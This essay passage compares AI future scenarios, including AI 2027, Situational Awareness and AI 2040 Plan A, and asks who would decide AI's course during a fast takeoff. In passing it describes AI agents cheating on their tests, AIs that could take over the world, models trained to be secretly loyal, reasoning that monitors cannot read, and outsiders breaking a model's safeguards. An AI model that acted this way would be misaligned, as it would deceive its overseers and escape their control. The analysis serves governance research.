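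He rejects ordinary regulation as too slow. He writes that careful evaluations and safety standards might suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but that managing takeoff will be "more like fighting a war". *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected early on that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would give regulators more time to prepare, but little more time to react if takeoff still lasted only a year.

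### Checks and balances

Aschenbrenner describes himself as a believer in the private sector who changed his mind about AGI after joining an AI company. In Situational Awareness he argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without help from staff, since AI would by then be doing most of their work. He thinks company boards offer little protection, because the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

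Aschenbrenner grants that the government is dangerous too, but he argues that laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain it. The American military could already seize power, he says, but these institutions have held for centuries. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions. He adds that nobody tries to check the government's nuclear arsenal by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

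Situational Awareness makes a strong argument against private control, but the argument is weak where it relies on generals to restrain the government. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would have no need to fear coups or popular revolts. A President with the same army would have no generals who could refuse his orders. Courts and legislatures also rely on people to carry out their decisions. Superintelligence could therefore weaken the restraints that Aschenbrenner trusts to control The Project. He applies this point to chief executives and the Chinese Communist Party, but not to the US government.

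*Liberty by Design* develops this objection, arguing that an executive branch with superintelligence would be too strong to control through new laws alone, so legislators and judges would need AI of their own to oversee it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate, national and US-led allied projects, and warns that officials could misuse a national one to undermine democracy. It judges an allied project less secure than a national one but more secure than a corporate one, and finds no consensus among specialists about which is best. Moving the decisions to Washington would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, although this doesn't make a chief executive a safer choice.

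*Implications of the AI security gap* agrees that companies are nowhere near able to keep out a determined state, but predicts that doing so would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. If so, the government would lose some of the lead it was trying to protect. The Project also assumes that few others can build such systems. Aschenbrenner expected two or three leading developers, with openly available models a couple of years behind. A commenter on *How did Leopold do* described a later grading of his forecasts that marked this one wrong, because Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. The same grading listed his forecast of The Project as undecided.

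Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, so a reader could dislike The Project and still expect it to happen. *Against Aschenbrenner* replies that his essay helps bring about the dangerous world it describes.

### How such a project might work

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) took up the practical questions. Over 12 months, Harris and Harris, of Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They share Aschenbrenner's alarm about security. One former special forces operator who toured a data centre described an attack costing under $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months.

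Harris and Harris are less confident about the state. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that it could run such a project well from day to day. They therefore favour a partnership in which the companies keep building the AI while a government department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises and closely monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Officials would then depend on the companies for information, and dozens of people on both sides complained that some companies already filter what they tell the government. Harris and Harris want overseers to talk constantly to the technical researchers without going through executives.

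Harris and Harris also differ from Aschenbrenner on funding. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. Harris and Harris doubt that Congress would replace this spending unless AI had already produced warning signs so severe that it was too late to start a secure project. They would keep private investors by paying them from sales of any models that were safe to sell, so shareholders and customers would still have a role. Congress would still have to approve major government funding, but they recommend funding that doesn't expire at the end of the year, and acknowledge that Congress gives up some power by granting it.

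They are blunter than Aschenbrenner about oversight. American checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", they write, and even a perfectly secure project would leave "a small handful of people" in control. Secrecy makes this worse, because each person added to the group could leak information. Their evidence has limits. They redacted parts of the text, quote most of their sources anonymously and seldom give numbers for who agreed with what. Many of the interviewees worked in AI companies or national security, so their support for treating AI as a weapon is weak evidence of how voters or most legislators would see it.

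In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts to ask how such a project could be made safer if it happens, without arguing for or against centralisation. Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers granted by Congress, that would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new one internally. She bases it partly on the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The President appoints that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. Unlike her proposed board, it can only make recommendations.

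The project would need a supermajority of the board to pass each major checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify its size, but if the committee in *AI 2027* had needed two-thirds to keep using Agent-4, its 6–4 vote would have failed. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately, as workers can on a Toyota production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. An inspector general would check whether the project was following its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

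These rules would be hard to follow during a race. Before each checkpoint, the researchers would have to show that going ahead was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody yet knows how to show this for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects pauses. She also wants the people who assess China's progress to work separately from those building the AI, because several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take unnecessary risks.

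Courts could matter more than Aschenbrenner allows. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let a President monopolise the computing power needed for frontier models, but that experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. She sets aside the wider danger of concentrated power, but wants a plan for responding to a coup by people within the project. The response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, and intervention would work only if the armed forces didn't already depend on the project's AI.

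## Scenarios that put governments, markets or society at the centre

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario in which companies no longer make the most important decisions. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, companies publish almost all their research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

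The scenario, subtitled *Plan A*, is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", according to its authors, whereas AI 2027 was a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to both, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good choices because the story stipulates it, while every other country pursues its own interests. The change of protagonists therefore doesn't show that the authors have changed their forecast, and their stated odds suggest that they haven't. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed guide to the scenario, reports that five of them gave Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. All five thought the most likely path was Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed, and gave it 25 to 50 per cent. An interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) came with a slightly higher range of 5 to 20 per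 cent for Plan A "or something like it".

The paper predicts that dozens of companies would catch up if governments adopted the plan. Readers can fairly question that prediction, even though nobody is forecasting that a president will allow it to happen.

### How two governments buy ten years

Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election. In 2029 the President says the race to superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation. China accepts because its leaders are worried about job losses, unrest and rogue AI, and about what America might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

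The two governments don't trust each other, so they begin by having owners of large data centres and the factories that supply them declare what they have bought and sold, and by sending inspectors to each other's countries. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the computing power used for AI. All new training stops for about six months, while existing models remain available to customers. Training resumes in 2030 in monitored data centres, under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries hold it there while researchers work on alignment. Regulators start to loosen the rules in 2040.

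During the 2030s, regulators try to hold back new algorithms and let AI improve mostly through extra computing power, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't make the world forget an algorithm. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal between the two countries collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them, so neither could gain by walking away.

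The two main reasons given for not waiting longer than about a decade are that arms control treaties tend to lapse and that a project running secretly on hidden chips might produce dangerous AI within somewhat more than ten years.

The same people wrote AI 2027 and AI 2040 and changed few of their views about the technology, so comparing the two scenarios comes close to isolating the effect of changing the main actors. In estimates that Hamamoto reproduces, Eli Lifland expects about one year between an AI that automates coding and one that could take over the world under Plan D, and about six years under Plan A. Takeoff in AI 2027 is too fast for outsiders to intervene, while in AI 2040 two governments intervene early enough to change its speed.

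The comparison is imperfect because the default date for fully automated AI research also moved from 2027 to 2030. That puts a presidential election before takeoff, while in both endings of AI 2027 a superintelligence already exists when Americans vote in November 2028. Some of the President's extra influence therefore comes from the later date. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, a few weeks before the winner of that election would take office.

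### Why the research becomes public

A regulator who has to decide whether a new training method is safe needs advice from people who have seen the latest results, and nearly all of them now work for the companies concerned. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, proposes to end this dependence by publishing almost everything except the finished models. Academics and rival companies could then look for mistakes in a safety case, and judges and legislators could see whether a regulator was treating a company fairly. A company or government would also find it much harder to train an AI to be secretly loyal to it, because anyone could inspect the training steps.

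Companies would do their research in special data centres that keep logs of their code, their experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. Members of the public could request anything from these logs. They could also buy computing time in the data centres and run their own experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as a company's researchers. Model weights and much of the training data would not be released, and a cap of about one megabyte a second on data leaving the centres would make them hard to smuggle out. Ordinary customers' conversations would not go into the public logs.

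Publishing algorithms helps other companies catch up, and the limit on capabilities gives them time to do it. Publishing also removes much of the reason to race. A company that finds a better algorithm today gains an advantage over its competitors, but under Plan A they would all see it at once. According to Plan A, this would discourage research into AIs that reason in a form people can't read. Such reasoning might make models more capable but harder to monitor.

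The drawback of publicity is that secret projects could read the research too. The paper very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects under full publicity, 47 per cent if auditors published only redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside a sealed site. It still favours publicity, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Aschenbrenner, who wanted to lock down the same algorithms, made the opposite judgment.

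### What companies still decide

Under Plan A, companies still own and run the data centres, train the models, choose how to align them and sell them. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* stresses that the plan doesn't propose nationalisation, and that private companies would solve alignment by trial and error while regulators banned only the most obviously dangerous research. But a company could no longer decide alone how fast to go, what to keep secret or whether a doubtful model was safe enough to use internally. OpenBrain is the protagonist of AI 2027 because it makes those decisions. Companies would also make much less money in the short run.

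Customers would gain some of the power the companies lost. If dozens of companies in several countries sold similar models, people who distrusted one could switch to another. Kokotajlo compares this market to the food market, in which many similar products compete and each lists its ingredients on the label.

In one episode, set in 2031, governments make the final decision about a company's research. A Chinese company makes progress on an AI that could keep learning on the job. Researchers around the world notice within days and argue about it in public, because such an AI could pick up new abilities after its safety tests. Chinese regulators want to allow the research, but American regulators want to ban it. The US President telephones Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

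Plan A greatly increases the number of people who know what is going on but does much less to increase the number who decide. OpenBrain's staff would have kept a discovery like this to themselves. Here everyone knows about it, and the public argument alarms the American side enough to act. But two heads of state still choose the outcome, and no court or legislature has a vote.

### Objections to Plan A

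*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the 2031 episode as evidence that the plan is only half finished. The critic argues that countries usually sign agreements to replace threats with rules, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they set up a system for settling disputes. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want to put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve disagreements. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thought even their loose arrangement would improve on the status quo.

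The same critic doubts that China would think it needed a deal. American models were perhaps eight months ahead, but China led in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else, and its leaders might not believe that an eight-month gap could be fatal. The author conceded that this would weaken the case for China's agreement, though America would have more reason to sign if it were losing its lead. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports another doubt, that China might accept equality with America in AI but refuse any treaty that made American superiority permanent. If so, Mowshowitz thinks, there may be no terms that both sides would accept.

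American companies are at least as big an obstacle. *AI 2040 Plan A* expects the leading ones to oppose the plan, along with much of the executive branch. A reader's digest, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, points out that the scenario doesn't pursue the problem because it assumes a US government that acts wisely. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, supports the aim but thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely. Full transparency would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. The companies could also go to court, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, which the government may not take without compensation.

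A commenter on the launch post asked why the government wouldn't take the companies over. Voters dislike them, the Defense Production Act offers a possible legal route, and a candidate who promised a takeover would win more votes than one who promised inspections. A takeover would bring the scenario close to Aschenbrenner's. If the commenter is right, even a government that wanted to slow down might not leave dozens of private companies in business.

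Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist at an AI company, objected that moving power from companies to the state only changes who holds it, and that monitored data centres would greatly help an authoritarian government. The authors replied that a president can already commandeer a company or block its exports, and that publicity would at least let people see such powers in use. One commenter thought the reply made these powers sound too easy to use, because a president who tries them uses up political capital and may lose in court. According to Hamamoto, the authors later softened the reply and withdrew two of its claims.

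Other objections concern what would happen after the deal. The economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compared to "science fantasy". Tom Davidson argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the world would pile up computing power and banned algorithms throughout the 2030s. If the deal then broke down, a defector could use all of them at once, and takeoff might be much faster than if nobody had waited. The planned destruction of data centres is meant to prevent this, so the risk depends largely on whether governments would go through with it. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained of "selective optimism", because readers can't easily tell which lucky events the authors expect and which they only hope for.

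By late July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order of events and thought America should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argued that this would also slow China down, since much of China's progress builds on America's. Congress and American regulators would matter more at the start, and the summit with China would matter less. He told Axios, for its *First look* at the plan, that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good", whether or not anyone would listen.

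### When a training run or a market decides

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025 under the title *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. The online version, *The future of AI*, sorts them by whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates development or many compete. Each scenario has two endings. CFG wrote them to help policymakers test their plans against different futures. It received informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027, so its scenarios aren't wholly independent of AI 2027.

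In the *Plateau* scenario, companies run short of good training data, AI agents learn to cheat on their tests, and investors lose interest. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, stakes its future on a training run five times larger than any for a public model. The run succeeds in one ending and fails in the other. Unlike the committee vote in AI 2027, this result could not have been changed by a better-informed or braver insider.

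When the run disappoints, AI shares crash and start-ups close, but people keep using the cheap, modest AI that many companies offer. When it succeeds, outsiders shape most of what follows, largely for the worse. A rival called OmniAI matches the result within months and releases its own model for anyone to download. In December 2027 a group of outside researchers breaks the model's safeguards. Criminals use the altered models to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, and America, the European Union and China ban the open release of large models. Governments had not acted on earlier calls for regulation from civil society groups, partly because public services relied on free models.

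In another of the five, *Big AI*, agents transform whole industries but still need human oversight. After a series of deepfake crises, the US government moves to restrict open models, and investors press for closed ones. A few companies come to control the software that people use for daily life, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. The companies gain this power in public view, through customers, investors and a regulation that happens to favour them.

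A scenario can also have no protagonist. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* rates its futures on six scales, including security, international cooperation and how widely the benefits spread. Its *Take-Off* scenario has substantial growth, widespread job losses and misaligned AI, and rates badly on all three of these scales. Officials can learn from this what to prepare for, but the ratings can't show whose decision would have led to a better outcome.

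### When nobody decides

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and the more it does so, the less reason it has to care what people want.

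Competition makes this hard to stop. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising that weaken support for limits on it. In this account, chief executives are richer than voters but not much freer, because a board would replace a chief executive who refused to automate.

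Under this argument, people could still react, because they would keep their votes and property for some time and well-behaved AI advisers might warn them of what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, since someone who understands a competitive pressure may still be unable to resist it. They don't show how quickly people would lose their influence, or that governments would fail to act while they still could.

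Their argument also exposes a difficulty in Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans in that scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone else can live well on a citizens' dividend, which the government funds with permit fees for computing power and robots. The government would hardly need its citizens' work or income tax. Citizens would still have elections and public information about how companies train their AIs, but a strike would no longer be much of a threat.

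### When adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate advances in AI from its adoption. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, so in their account a hospital or an insurer can matter as much as an AI laboratory.

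One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is an AI tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when independent researchers checked how it performed in hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Hospital use revealed problems the developer didn't know about, whereas in company-centred scenarios insiders usually know the most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep adoption slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because buyers become careful and regulators require evidence.

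Internal deployment is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the first important user of its own models, and it can put them to work on AI research without a hospital's trust or a regulator's permission. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold that research back, and might even leave the public further behind. Their view therefore also depends on research inside a company being unable to get far ahead of the outside world. One reason they give for this is that much useful knowledge comes only from trying things out in real settings, where people set the limits.

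### Separating the cast from the speed

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* disagree mostly about speed, and their choice of central actors depends on it. If takeoff lasted nine months, the hospitals and regulators in *AI as Normal Technology* would have no time to affect the outcome. If it lasted decades, the October 2027 committee vote in *AI 2027* would be one decision among thousands, and OpenBrain's leaders could hardly settle the future with it.

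A slow pace isn't enough to give outsiders control. In *Big AI* they have years to act and the companies still win, and in *Gradual Disempowerment* they have time but steadily lose the means to use it. The outcomes differ because the scenarios make different assumptions about markets and political power. *AI 2040* differs from *AI 2027* mainly because it gives the President better judgment and a cooperative rival, though the later starting date also helps.

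The comparison is uneven because the two AI Futures Project scenarios follow events step by step, while Kulveit and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor make general arguments, so they don't have to specify what a particular judge or buyer would do in a particular month. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) asked for rival scenarios in similar detail, both predictions and recommendations, because writing a plan out as a story can reveal contradictions that go unnoticed in a general argument.

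| Work | Protagonist | Assumed speed | Decisive mechanism | Regulators | Courts | Markets | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain, then a joint committee, then the AIs | Takeoff within about a year | Secret use of AI for AI research, then a 6–4 vote | Arrive too late | No rulings | Pay for the research and prompt some releases | Mostly see weaker models |
| *Situational Awareness* | AI researchers, then the US government | Takeoff within about a year | A government project absorbs the companies | Too slow for takeoff | A general restraint, with no cases | Pay for data centres before the takeover | Wait for civilian versions |
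| *AI 2040* | The US President, with China's leaders | About a year by default; the deal stretches it to about six | A verified agreement and public research | Set a shared limit and ban dangerous methods | Can use public evidence to check regulators | Dozens of companies compete | Can switch companies and inspect research |
| *Plateau*, from CFG | None throughout; FrontierAI at the branch | Progress levels off, then revives in one ending | Whether a training run works | Ban large open models after attacks | No part in the plot | Investors withdraw or return | Adapt AI to local needs, or misuse it |
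| *Gradual Disempowerment* | None | Gradual | Competition to replace people | Lose independence as states need people less | Weaken with the rest of the state | Reward automation | Lose influence as workers and citizens |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | None; many organisations adopt AI separately | Decades | Adoption | Set conditions for risky uses | Apply ordinary law | Reward products that work reliably | Find faults and decide what to adopt |

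## The argument that fast, secret AI research leaves decisions to insiders

A fast takeoff doesn't by itself make a company the protagonist. If everyone could watch it happen, rivals, officials and the press would still have some room to act. The case for the cast of *AI 2027* combines speed with secrecy, and it has four premises:

- AI automates AI research, so the company that builds a powerful model is also its first important user.
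- One company leads the others by months.
- That company keeps its best models inside.
- Takeoff ends before courts, legislatures or foreign governments can respond.

If all of these are true, only the people who control the model and the officials they have briefed can act in time. The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on insiders being wise or outsiders being foolish. Even an outsider with good judgment would be too late if they heard about a model only after it had designed its successor. Slow adoption elsewhere, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, wouldn't refute the argument.

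### Nine months from coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* dates its milestones by estimating how long human researchers alone would take to get from each one to the next, then shortening that time to account for the expected speedup from AI. This speedup, called the AI R&D progress multiplier, covers only algorithmic progress and rises steeply in 2027.

| Date | OpenBrain's best model for research | Multiplier |
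|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which codes well but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
| August 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher, which does for all the thinking in AI research what Agent-3 does for coding | 25 |
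| September 2027 | Agent-4, a single copy of which is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

A superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one, follows in November, and superintelligence in December.

In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by only four, because coding is just one part of the research. Agent-3 is weaker at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and experiments take time and computing power.

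If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one replaces it, OpenBrain does 32 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research from March to July (3 × 4 + 2 × 10), another 25 months' worth in August, and 50 in September. That is almost nine years of research in seven months, nearly half of it in the last month. A regulator who learned about Agent-3 at the start of March and took six months to respond would face a company that had done almost five years of research in the meantime.

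Algorithmic progress can also reach a limit. *AI 2027* gives the example of a multiplier of 100 when the cost of training a given model normally halves every year. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levelled off. So the argument also depends on superintelligence arriving before that limit is reached.

### How quickly outsiders would have to move

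Outsiders can change the outcome only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce < time left

In *AI 2027*, outsiders have nine months to intervene, from the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027 until December. The public first hears about Agent-4 through a leak in October, seven months into that period. Outsiders then have two months to agree on a response and make OpenBrain comply.

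The table slows this timetable to 75 and 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which are two estimates of how fast AI has actually moved. It also shows the timetable at the slow end of the writers' own range.

| Pace | Length of takeoff | Time left if the leak comes at the same stage of the story | Time left if the leak comes after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in *AI 2027* | 9 months | 2 months | 2 months |
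| 75 per cent | 12 months | 2.7 months | 5 months |
| 65 per cent | 13.8 months | 3.1 months | 6.8 months |
| Five times slower | 45 months | 10 months | 38 months |

This scaling is a simplification. The two percentages come from predictions about 2025, before takeoff, and takeoff need not slow down in proportion. When the AI Futures Project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff as well, it got a two-year takeoff, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The writers also thought the pace could be five times faster, in which case the October leak would leave outsiders about 12 days.

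The last two columns differ because outsiders find out in different ways. If a whistleblower comes forward only when an AI does something alarming, a slower takeoff also delays the warning, so outsiders gain little time. If outsiders learn about new models on a fixed schedule, such as through reports a company must file every few months, they gain nearly all the extra time.

More institutions can act within two months than *AI 2027* allows for. An executive order can take effect immediately, as President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries did on 27 January 2017. A federal judge in Seattle blocked that ban nationwide a week later. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, and the President signed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trials take far longer. For example, the US government sued Google over its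 dominance in search in October 2020, the trial began in September 2023, and the judge ruled in August 2024. If that lawsuit had started on the first day of a takeoff five times slower than the one in *AI 2027*, the ruling would have come about two weeks after superintelligence was reached.

Fast research therefore leaves too little time for trials and most ordinary lawmaking. It leaves enough for injunctions and emergency laws, but these face other obstacles. A judge can block only conduct that probably breaks an existing law, and only if someone with the right to sue knows about it. Nobody in *AI 2027* points to a law against running Agent-4 inside the company. Congress passed the Patriot Act quickly partly because the Justice Department had wanted many of its powers for years. Legislators who had never heard of Agent-4 would have to start from nothing, and they would disagree about what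 to do.

The executive branch has an advantage at every step. OpenBrain briefs the White House in February 2027, before takeoff starts, so the President doesn't have to wait for a leak. He can decide alone, and he commands the agencies that would enforce his decision. Courts and Congress depend on the same agencies to enforce theirs. The argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that insiders would decide than for the claim that a company would, because the President is the insider who can act fastest.

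The argument also applies only to outsiders who start late. If Congress had passed a law in 2026 requiring outside review before a company used a model like Agent-4 internally, nobody would need to write one in October 2027. But legislators would have to act on a forecast, and forecasters have disagreed by years about when such models will arrive.

### How much AI research AI now does

The evidence that AI is starting to automate AI research has become much stronger in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's agents finished, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running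 of finished models.

This unevenness limits the overall speed-up. If agents did 46 per cent of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work, or larger, because agents can run experiments that people wouldn't have time for. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

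METR, the model evaluator, has published the most direct outside measurement. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. It may not apply to less clearly defined work, where success is harder to measure.

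A doubling of overall progress looks small beside the multipliers in *AI 2027*, but it would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as fast.

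Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast, close to Cotra's figure, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares an April survey, in which Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of about four times, with a METR study that found only 1.04 to 1.2 times for coding. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

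Models can also improve faster for reasons largely unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thought that other causes had probably mattered more than automated research in late 2025. Even so, OpenAI's and METR's findings together make it hard to argue that AI contributes little to AI research.

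### How the forecasts have moved

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had gone at 65 per cent of the pace predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent.

These averages combine accurate and inaccurate predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that *AI 2027* predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 per cent. The AI Futures Project also judged that AI's help with research was behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. The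 project is assessing its own predictions, and they cover the period before AI research takes off in the scenario, so accuracy in 2025 would be weak evidence that the predictions for 2027 are right.

Within months, METR's findings changed the estimate of how much AI helps with research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the findings implied AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's rough formula gives a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic progress (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7). OpenBrain passes that point around January 2027 in the scenario, which puts Anthropic two or three months ahead.

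After publishing *AI 2027*, the team moved its forecasts later, then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, the whole team forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The team also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

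This is the strongest current support for the scenario's timetable, but much of it depends on one assessment of one company. In August, the probability of a 1.7-fold or greater speed-up by November was below 4 per cent even in the team's most aggressive model. The team's forecasting methods also still produce different dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028, and adjusting the main model to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, all the dates that rely on it are too early.

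An early start to takeoff also doesn't mean that takeoff will be short. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. If takeoff lasted two years and a leak came at the same stage as in *AI 2027*, outsiders would have a little over five months to respond. Congress could pass an emergency law in that time, but a court could hardly hold a trial like Google's. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, and a faster takeoff would leave outsiders less time.

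### What stays inside, and who leads

METR also has evidence on how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. For February and March 2026, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for a 50 per cent success rate and judged that companies' internal models probably reached 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For an 80 per cent success rate, the figures were about 1.5 hours and 3 to 4 hours. Kokotajlo estimated in April that time horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, the internal models were at least seven weeks ahead at 50 per cent success and about four to six months ahead at 80 per cent. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and its successors to itself for about six months before it releases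 Agent-3-mini, a gap at the upper end of these estimates. The uncertainty is large, since the 12-hour figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 61 hours.

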